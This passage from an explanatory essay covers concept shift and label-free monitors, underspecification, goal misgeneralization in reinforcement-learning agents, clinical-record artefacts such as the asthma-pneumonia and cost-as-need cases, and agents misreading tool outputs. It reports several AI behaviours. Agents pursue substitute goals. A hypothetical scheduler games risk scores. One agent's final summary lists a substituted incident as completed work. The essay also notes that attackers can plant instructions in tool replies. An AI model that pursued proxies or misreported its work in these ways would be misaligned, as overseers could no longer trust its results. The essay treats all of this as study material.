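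Both rules are correct on the first three records. After the switch, the rule that ignores the unit gives everyone sugar. It treats the patient at 54 mg/dL correctly only by luck, and it also gives sugar to a patient at 360 mg/dL.

### When the meaning changes but the inputs do not

A simple monitor could catch this switch, because numbers like 3 and 5 never appeared in training. Other changes in meaning don't affect which numbers appear or how often. For example, if a software update attached each glucose reading to the patient in the next bed, a patient whose record shows 360 might actually be at 54.

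Statisticians write the distribution of inputs as p(x), and the probability that action a is right given input x as p(a | x). They call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift, and a change in p(a | x) concept shift. The bed error is pure concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

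Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples set aside before training. These examples come from the same source as the training data and follow the same convention, so high held-out accuracy doesn't show that the model checks the convention. After deployment, developers often monitor only the inputs, because the right answers arrive late or never.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how much such a monitor can miss. They studied models that receive a table of labeled examples and predict the labels of new rows. The monitor they tested needs no labels for the new rows. To simulate a change of meaning, they reassigned the correct labels without changing the inputs. The models' accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They scored the monitor on how well it distinguished changed data from ordinary data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is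 perfect. On nine of ten datasets, its score stayed within 0.03 of its no-change baseline. It reached 0.79 on the tenth, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs. When the researchers instead changed how common each label was, which usually does alter the inputs, the monitor scored at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a more elaborate monitor, which tracks how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. It cannot detect pure concept shift either, because the same inputs to the same model produce the same contributions.

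Some methods adjust for shift instead of detecting it, but they have to assume that something stays fixed. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) allows outcomes to become more or less common, but assumes that a given outcome in a given context keeps producing the same distribution of readings. Such a method could handle a ward that admits sicker patients, but not a new unit of measurement, because that changes the readings each outcome produces.

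### Underspecification

The general problem is usually called underspecification, the name D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. The researchers trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to check a particular behavior.

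D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a misleading clue improves training performance, as when surgeons' ink marks help a model recognize skin cancer. The training data in those cases favor the wrong rule. The glucose records fit both rules equally well, so a developer could require the model to read the unit without losing any accuracy.

One of their stress tests suits the glucose example. A tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks whether the answer changes. Replacing "90 mg/dL" with "5 mmol/L" should leave the treatment the same. The test takes little work, but someone has to suspect the unit first, and the Ariane and NATS failures show how easily experienced engineers overlook a condition they could have tested.

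Later work has looked for ways to expose the alternatives. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of models to find predictive features that ordinary training ignores, and combined those features into a better model. They also concluded that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data does not show which model will do best on unfamiliar data. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two models to infer temperature from different sets of chemical sensors. The models had similar accuracy, calibration and resistance to noise, yet disagreed by an amount that varied systematically with the temperature. Žliobaitė recommends training several models and comparing their outputs. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because models that all learned from mg/dL records and ignore the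 unit will agree on the wrong treatment when given a value in another unit.

### Goal misgeneralization

A similar ambiguity occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents could miss it and run skillfully to the end. This became less likely when more training levels had the coin in a random place.

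Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent still collected 59.13% of the moved coins, but a program that moved right and jumped at random collected 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves as though it has a different goal. In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included the penalties. In the notation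 above, the partner's path is x and the kind of partner is k, which changed from expert to saboteur.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from misspecification, in which developers give the system an imperfect goal. The agent with the partner had a correct reward throughout. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of the result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if two goals call for the same behavior in every training condition but very different behavior elsewhere, and if training doesn't favor one capable agent over another. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. Shah and colleagues' examples don't show the frequency either, since they designed many of them to show the failure.

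*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy in which a second program keeps searching for training situations where the agent does much worse than it could. These tend to be situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different actions. But the search can only vary what the simulator allows, so a simulator that always reports glucose in mg/dL would never produce a reading in another unit. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a model misbehave broadly.

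### Wrong belief or wrong goal

Suppose an AI agent gives sugar to a patient whose record shows a blood sugar level of 5, measured in mmol/L. The agent may have the right goal but falsely believe the level is 5 mg/dL. Or its goal may be to get the number in the field above 70, whatever the number means. Both explanations fit everything the agent did in training. The distinction hardly applies to the simple rules in the table, because they don't represent a patient or a goal. It matters for agents because correct information should fix a false belief but not a wrong goal.

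Watching the agent for longer may not reveal the assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behavior does not uniquely determine what it wants and how it plans, even with a preference for simple explanations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's beliefs can remain uncertain even when its goal is known. In an example from the paper, a medical AI could have either of two internal models of a disease. Both fit all the available data, but they favor opposite treatments for patients when a second drug controls their blood pressure.

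An experiment can reveal more about a system's goal by correcting its belief about the input and changing nothing else. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI weather reporter that learns its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its goal is to describe the weather, it will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from other measurements. If it keeps reporting "no wind", its goal may be to report what the gauge shows.

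A researcher could rerun the glucose agent on the same case with one added sentence stating that the value is in mmol/L, and separately ask it for the patient's level in mg/dL. If the agent answers 90 and withholds the sugar, the original error was probably a false belief. If it answers 90 and gives sugar anyway, a false belief no longer explains the error well. The researcher could then let the agent switch the display to mg/dL, which changes the 5 to 90 without affecting the patient. An agent trying to raise the number has a reason to switch, but one trying to help the patient does not, because it already knows the unit.

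The experiment also needs a control. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) recommends checking that an intervention changes the target behavior more than closely related behavior. Here, the added sentence should not stop the agent from giving sugar to a patient at 3 mmol/L, who needs it. If it does, the sentence may have made the agent reluctant to treat anyone.

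A third possibility is that the agent has the right belief and a suitable goal but doesn't act on them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a small maze. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned, although the researchers' estimate of its position was less precise after reasoning. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The figures are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. Still, the three failures show that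 a correct answer about the situation doesn't guarantee a suitable action.

There may also be no exact fact about what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that even a person who says they left something at home may have no definite belief about where in the home it is. An agent that reads "5" may have no belief about the unit until someone asks.

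### Whether broad training data solves the problem

The formal argument assumes that k never varies in training, but large language models learn from text that contains both glucose units, many currencies and several date formats. A rule that ignored these differences would do badly in training, so in many everyday cases large models should learn to infer the convention from context. If a table comes from a Toronto hospital and most of its glucose values lie between 4 and 9, a capable model should easily recognize that the unit is mmol/L.

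This objection holds only partly for the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Their developers train them on millions of artificial tasks, each with its own relationship between inputs and labels, so the models learn to infer that relationship from labeled examples. Given enough examples of Toronto patients with the right treatments, such a model could infer that 5 is normal. But the models' accuracy collapsed when the labels changed meaning, because the examples in their input still showed the old meaning and led them to infer the wrong relationship.

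Context can mislead a language model in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables before solving an arithmetic problem. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example had included a question. Current models are far more capable and would probably not make this mistake.

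Rare variation in the training data may not reveal the assumption either. If one training record in ten thousand uses mmol/L, a rule that ignores the unit performs almost as well in training as one that reads it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents that trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. They had never received a reward for a shield, but the habit had done little to reduce their reward in training.

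Even a model that has learned both conventions thoroughly can only use the evidence in front of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of convention k after seeing x and c is proportional to

P(k) × P(x, c | k)

The first term is how common the convention is, and the second is how often it produces this value and this cue. Suppose that out of a million glucose records with no unit, 100,000 are in mmol/L and 1,000 of those read 20. Of the other 900,000, which are in mg/dL, only 90 read 20. The probability that a record reading 20 is in mmol/L is then 1,000 / 1,090, or about 92%. A larger model may estimate this figure more accurately, but it can't get closer to certainty without more information. Insulin could kill the other 8% of patients, so the best action is to ask for the unit, which a model is more likely to do if its training rewarded asking.

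Sometimes two conventions produce exactly the same inputs equally often. For example, a realistic emergency drill and a real emergency may generate identical messages. The model then can't use the input to tell which convention applies, so it can only go by how common each one was in its training. If most of the apparent emergencies in its training were drills, it will probably treat a real one as a drill.

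## Predictive models trained on fields that record something else

The glucose alarm failed because the unit changed after training. A model can also go wrong when nothing changes, if a field never recorded what its name suggests. Health records contain many such fields. Their names refer to the patient, but an entry exists only because someone examined the patient, ordered a test or sent a bill. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, give the example of the date beside a diabetes diagnosis, which records when a doctor made the diagnosis. The patient may have had diabetes for years by then. The billing code for that visit may reflect insurers' payment rules more than the patient's reason for coming.

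Institutions can also cause gaps in a record. In *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data*, Darke, Cassidy and colleagues (2021) examined family doctors' records for about 230,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. For 67% of participants, registration with a practice preceded the electronic data by an average of 11.2 years. A program that started counting at registration would treat the years without data as free of illness.

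A model trained on such fields can still predict well as long as the institution keeps behaving as it did. Problems usually start when someone uses the predictions to decide what the institution should do.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one method produced rules people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

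The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the US scientific society AAAS, they reasoned that hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately. Many went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

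The model had learned an accurate statistic about the wrong situation. Its outcome field recorded whether patients died after the care they actually received, so for a patient with features x it estimated

P(death | x, usual care)

To decide whether to send a patient home, a doctor needs

P(death | x, care at home)

Patients whom intensive care saves have a much higher risk of dying at home than with that care. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die at home but only 5% die with intensive care. A model trained on records of the treated patients would predict a 5% risk. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would therefore send these patients home, and a fifth of them would die. The following year's records would show that asthma is dangerous, but retraining the model on them would correct the error too late for the patients who died.

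Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals normally give, so the low score for asthma is right for this purpose.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset, the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.77. The project still chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could also have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma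 patients, but they worried about patterns they hadn't found. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned, without anyone knowing, that pregnancy was protective.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients died. Their model added together a separate risk score for each feature, so a doctor could inspect every feature as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on patients set aside for testing, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't confirmed it.

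Repairing such a model is harder than finding the fault. A doctor can set the asthma score to zero or make it positive, but can't tell from the records how large it should be. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may not help either, because the scores for related features change when one is removed. The dataset also has columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the protective effect of intensive care could reappear in their scores.

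### When a doctor orders a test

The record of a laboratory test contains information about the patient's body, in the result, and about the doctor's thinking, in the time of the order. Agniel and colleagues measured how well each predicts three-year survival. They studied 272 common tests and 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in a single year, 2005 to 2006. For each test, they picked one result at random from each patient who had taken it. They then predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race, plus either the result or the timing. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same type, the time since that test.

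In the models that used pairs of consecutive tests, timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 types of test (68%). This excludes 36 types for which neither timing nor results improved the prediction. Including them lowers the share to 56%.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive for three years than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. The survival rate was 85.4% for the 4 a.m. group, compared with 93.0% for 4 p.m. patients with abnormally low counts and 91.4% for those with abnormally high counts. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them, so the hour reflects symptoms and doctors' impressions that may appear nowhere else in the data. The hour also reflects where the patient was, since early-morning tests are mostly for people already in the hospital, but location explained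 only part of the difference in survival.

For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with significantly different odds of survival. The odds were usually worse, but they were better for 22 tests, including the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups.

All of this can make a prediction more accurate, and Agniel and colleagues recommend using it deliberately. They also note that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. An automated scheduler might, if its developers rewarded it for lowering predicted risk. It could move tests from 4 a.m. to 4 p.m., which would improve the scores but delay diagnoses by 12 hours.

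A more likely mistake is to use such a model to decide which patients need a doctor's attention. It would tend to pick out the patients doctors are already worried about, because it detects that worry. A patient with a dangerous condition that nobody has thought to test for would look healthy.

The meaning of a test's time also depends on the hospital. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready when doctors make their rounds. An early test in such a hospital may indicate only that the patient stayed overnight. According to the same review, researchers attributed 24-hour variation in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body's internal clock, but later work found that the variation came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often.

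Some laboratory values vary with the time of day for biological reasons, so the hour isn't purely a record of what doctors did. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple to compare timing with results. A model that included diagnoses and medications would probably gain less from timing. Their data are now about 20 years old. The researchers expected their general finding to last but warned that a model built on doctors' habits might work only at the two hospitals they studied.

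The amount of data in a patient's record also reflects how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth health category, who had severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in the healthiest category. A developer who trains only on patients with plenty of data, hoping for better quality, will therefore unintentionally select sicker patients.

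### Cost as a measure of need

The outcome field in the pneumonia data did record deaths, but developers sometimes have no field for the outcome they care about and use a related one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to help the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program's risk score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

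Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The program did not use race as an input, and it was unbiased in the sense that it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including transportation, work, child care, discrimination, and mistrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the mix of reasons, the cost field recorded the care people received, so it also reflected whatever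 had kept them from receiving more.

A finance department could use this score uncorrected to plan its budget, but when the score was used to distribute help, it put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

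They also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The group selected by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group selected by cost, so predicting chronic conditions would make the program somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they retrained a version of the algorithm on health data.

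A count of chronic conditions also depends on the health care system, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked measurements such as blood pressure and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were also sicker by these measures. If doctors diagnosed Black patients less often, the true gap in illness would be larger than the count suggests.

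Doctors had a chance to correct the selection. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw information from the records before deciding whether to enroll them. The enrolled group was 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. A doctor who sees a patient labeled "high risk" has no particular reason to suspect that the label refers to expected cost.

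### Placeholders that a model reads as measurements

The acne study's records used 0 for unavailable results. Other common placeholders are -1 and January 1, 1970. The date appears because many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so an empty date stored as zero becomes that day. If a clinic's software calculates the days since each patient's last visit, a new patient gets a figure of more than 20,000, which a model will treat as a very long absence.

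The pneumonia dataset lists a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues discovered this from an oddly shaped graph, then found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. Apparently everyone in that range had counted as normal and been given a 0.

It is possible to work out roughly what the model made of this. Caruana and colleagues adjusted each feature's score so that it averaged zero over all the training patients. If f(0) is the score for a recorded heart rate of 0, and m is the average score of the 9% of patients with any other value, then

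0.91 × f(0) + 0.09 × m = 0

so f(0) is about −0.1 × m. Very slow and very fast heart rates raised the predicted risk, which makes m positive and f(0) slightly negative. The model therefore treats a heart rate of 0 as a mildly good sign. This is correct for the 91%, but if a monitor sent a true 0 from a patient whose heart had stopped, the score would be the same. A hospital that recorded every normal heart rate would cause a different problem, because a rate of 80 lies in a range where the model had no examples.

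Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a similar placeholder. Healthy levels are between 10 and 20, but most patients had a 0, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues concluded that doctors typically didn't order the test for people who seemed healthy. Although the 0 was useless as a measurement, it recorded a doctor's opinion that helped predict risk, so simply deleting placeholders can make a model less accurate.

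The same confusion exists outside medicine. The Google paper *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes integer fields in production systems that contain codes for categories. A model that uses these codes as quantities will treat category 6 as twice category 3.

Companies often retrain their models automatically on recent data, which can let a placeholder get past the usual checks. For example, an online shop might look up each customer's age in another system, and a fault might make the lookup return -1. The shop's model keeps making predictions, and the faulty records enter its next training set. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that held-out records from the same period are likely to contain the same errors, so the new model passes its test and may then perform much worse in use. The paper recommends checking the data as well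 as the model.

### Whether newer clinical models avoid these errors

One standard remedy for a placeholder is a missing-value indicator, an extra yes-or-no field that records whether anyone took the measurement. The model then no longer has to treat 0 as a heart rate. But it can still learn from whether anyone measured the heart rate, which depends on habits that may change.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of models that predict bloodstream infections, warns that missing-value indicators are reliable only if the mix of reasons for missing results stays the same, which may not hold over long periods. A result may be missing because the system lost it or because a doctor considered the test unnecessary. The model itself can change this mix if doctors begin to order different tests in response to its predictions. Regular retraining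 can help, but the study advises developers to find out what has changed before they update a model.

*Clinical presence shift* is a recent name for a change in what staff record, or when they record it, while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats it as a combination of covariate shift and concept shift in the recorded data. If a hospital started entering normal heart rates, for example, the field would contain different numbers, and a 0 would no longer imply good health. A model trained under the old practice could then fail on the same patients.

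Developers often prepare a model for the data they have instead of the data it will receive. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) finds that developers have historically decided how to handle missing data with little regard for how clinics would use the finished model. For instance, a developer may discard every incomplete patient record and then sell the model to a hospital where most records are incomplete.

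*Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems* (Shi, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recording practices can differ. It compared the records of 138,706 diabetes patients at two American health systems, Kaiser Permanente Washington and Kaiser Permanente Northwest. Both had converted their data to the same format and coding systems, and their patients were similar in age and rates of common chronic diseases. Even after adjustment for patients' characteristics, the two systems used 8,348 of 65,935 medical codes (13%) at significantly different rates. Washington used 4,086 codes more than five times as often as Northwest, and another 2,744 less than a fifth as often.

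The systems also differed in how often they lacked a result for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. It was missing for 42% of patients in the Washington system and 5% in the Northwest system, partly because the Washington records did not include tests ordered by outside clinics. In the Northwest system, a missing HbA1c might well suggest that a patient rarely sees a doctor. A model that learned this pattern there would, if used in Washington, apply it to up to 31,151 people, some of whom had taken the test elsewhere.

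Shi and colleagues studied how the systems coded their data and did not test a prediction model, so their figures show how much opportunity there is for error, not how often models err. A developer can measure how much a particular model depends on recording habits by training a second model only on which tests patients had and when. If the second model predicts nearly as well as the full one, most of what the full model appears to have learned about medicine may instead be about how the hospital tests its patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports control analyses with a similar aim. It acknowledges that doctors test sicker patients more often and order tests when they suspect a problem, and measures how much these patterns contribute to its predictions.

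A language model given health records may well have learned from medical writing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it could flag a statistic that suggested otherwise. But it can't determine that a particular clinic's HbA1c results are on another company's computer unless the record or the prompt includes that fact.

### Confounding, poor labels and type assumptions

Epidemiologists already have names for these errors. They might say that treatment confounded the relationship between asthma and death, and that cost was a poor label for need. (Strictly, intensive care was a consequence of asthma rather than a separate cause, but a doctor still has to estimate what would happen under a different treatment.) Both diagnoses are correct, and the methods that go with them can solve problems that the idea of a type assumption cannot.

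We can see what the idea adds by asking how much an accurate description of a field, with no other information, would help its user. For the heart rates, the description solves most of the problem. A developer who learns that 0 means "normal or not measured" can move those entries into a separate field, and there was no confounding or faulty label to correct.

Labeling the care program's score "predicted cost next year" would have been a good start. The hospital would have known that the score didn't directly measure health, and it already had better information in its own records. The manufacturer already knew that the program predicted costs, and had chosen them because they were readily available and related to need. If a health system then read the score as a measure of need, the type assumption was about the model's output, which is also a field with a producer and a consumer.

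With asthma, the description would serve only as a warning. A doctor who saw a column named "died after usual hospital care" would be less likely to use it to decide who can safely stay home, but still wouldn't know how many asthma patients would die at home. Estimating that requires evidence about similar patients who received less care, or a causal argument from medical knowledge. Withholding treatment at random to get the evidence would usually be unethical.

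Hidden assumptions about what a field describes do not help explain the finding about laboratory timing. The field for the hour of an order records exactly what its name suggests, and even a perfect description of it would not change the statistics. Anyone who delayed a test to improve a patient's score would have understood the field correctly but mistaken a correlation for a cause.

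## How AI agents misread tool results and identifiers

A hospital's prediction model uses the same columns every day, so a developer can investigate each one before anyone relies on the model. An AI agent may encounter a tool for the first time during a task. It then has to infer what the fields mean from their names, any documentation that came with the tool, and similar fields in its training data.

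### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. Ana Ruiz writes that her lamp arrived broken, and the shop's policy is to refund the price. The agent has one tool that finds orders and another that refunds them.

Before the conversation starts, the model receives a description of each tool. The shop's developer wrote that the first tool "finds a customer's orders" and takes one argument, "customer". The developer knows that the shop stores prices in cents but didn't write this down, so the model never receives this information.

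When the model then writes the arguments for its call, it has Ana's full name and e-mail address, but the description doesn't specify which to use, and it sends "Ruiz". The search now covers everyone with that surname. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 types of agent failure, calls a related problem "context ambiguity", where it is clear to the agent what the user wants done but not which object to do it to.

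The shop's server replies in JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values:

```
{"orders": [{"id": 5521, "customer": "A. Ruiz",
  "item": "Lamp", "total": 4500, "state": "closed"}]}
```

JSON distinguishes numbers from text and lists, but it has no type for money and none that separates an order number from a customer number. The name "A. Ruiz" could refer to Ana or Alberto. An order status of "closed" could mean the item has arrived, the customer canceled, or the shop has already paid a refund.

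Next, the program that runs the agent inserts the reply into the model's input as text. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that prune or truncate long replies at this point. Shortening a reply could remove a second A. Ruiz further down the list, or a line outside the list that gives the unit for every order.

The model now has to interpret what is left. A lamp is more likely to cost $45 than $4,500, so a capable model may well guess that 4500 is in cents. It would have much less to go on if Ana had bought a sofa. (The reply may also contain an instruction that an attacker planted there, which the model could mistake for the shop's own.)

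Finally, the agent calls the refund tool with order 5521 and the amount 4500. If that tool takes amounts in dollars, the shop sends Ana 100 times the price of the lamp. A model that correctly read 4500 as cents will still make this mistake if it assumes both tools use the same unit. The tool returns "success", which confirms only that the payment went through.

### The right field from the wrong record

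Kate and colleagues tested how well models read tool replies. They collected real replies from six services, including hotel bookings, car rentals and company filings, and wrote 1,298 questions whose answers were in them. The replies averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service. GPT-4o, one of the 15 models they tested, answered at most 77% of the questions correctly.

The researchers then manually examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In some, the model had found the right field in the wrong record. For example, when asked for the area of one type of hotel room, it gave the area of another. In others, several fields had similar names. The reply about available rooms had fields named "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and a model could easily pick the wrong one.

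The paper's other experiments suggest that surrounding data made the replies harder to read, though the paper doesn't count how many failures each cause produced. Moving the relevant record to a different place in the reply changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. When the researchers removed everything irrelevant to the question, which they could do only because they already knew the answers, the average reply shrank from about 61,000 characters to 5,000 and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points.

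Newer models have replaced the best of these 15 and probably lose their place in a long reply much less often. They may still have trouble with the three name fields, because the difference between them depends on what the booking service meant. Kate and colleagues note that existing test sets remove this kind of ambiguity by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle it.

### Calls that succeed with the wrong meaning

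An agent can also give a tool an input with the wrong meaning. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which 11 agents worked in six departments, each with its own tools. Each of the 300 tasks required at least two departments to cooperate. The best of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of them, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

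For tasks that changed company records, the researchers compared the databases before and after. This exposed calls that the software accepted even though they recorded the wrong thing.

| Instruction | What the agent did | What the database then contained |
|---|---|---|
| Link a help article to an incident as "applied" | Used the argument "link_type" instead of "used_as" | "suggested", the default |
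| Create an incident in the category "software" | Left out the category | "inquiry-help", the default |
| Create a personnel task with the status "ready" | Set the status to "draft" | "draft" |
| Update incident INC_051 | Searched for it in the wrong field, then created a new incident | A new incident, INC_101, with INC_051 unchanged |

In the first two cases, the tool filled in a default value, and the result looked like a deliberate choice. If the tool had rejected the unknown argument "link_type", the agent could have corrected it.

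The fourth error did more damage. Each incident had an ID and a separate number, and the agent searched for the ID with a tool that expected the number. The search correctly found nothing, but the agent concluded that the incident didn't exist. A new incident, INC_101, took its place, and other agents then linked an article to it and arranged a meeting about it. The final summary listed INC_101 under completed work and described it as "originally requested as INC_051". Several models made similar substitutions.

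In a task that mentioned two employees and then referred to "the former", GPT-5.4 searched for a user named "Former Former". It found nobody and stopped without doing the rest of the task, but it left no false record.

Yu and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't report how often each occurred. We can't treat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 38% failure rate as a rate of misreading, because many tasks failed for other reasons, such as an agent forgetting to pass work to a colleague.

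### When a tool's description changes

An agent that understands a tool may misunderstand a later version of it. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 515 servers, programs that each offer a set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

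To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model revise 123 servers over five rounds while instructing it to keep existing functions working. They gave 12 models 201 tasks before and after the changes, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. In these three models, which are no longer the latest, planning errors and errors in interpreting tool results each rose by about 35%. Malformed calls did not increase significantly, so checking the format of the calls would have missed most of the decline.

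One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted a place name or a station code, and the agent at first found all the trains by entering the city names. A later version of the tool's description added that another tool could look up the codes. The agent then looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations, although the user had asked about the cities and their names would still have worked. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

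Such misreadings account for only part of the overall decline. Rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points on average, while adding a tool lowered them by 0.96, so some of the decline may have come from having more tools to choose from.

### Evidence attached to the wrong thing

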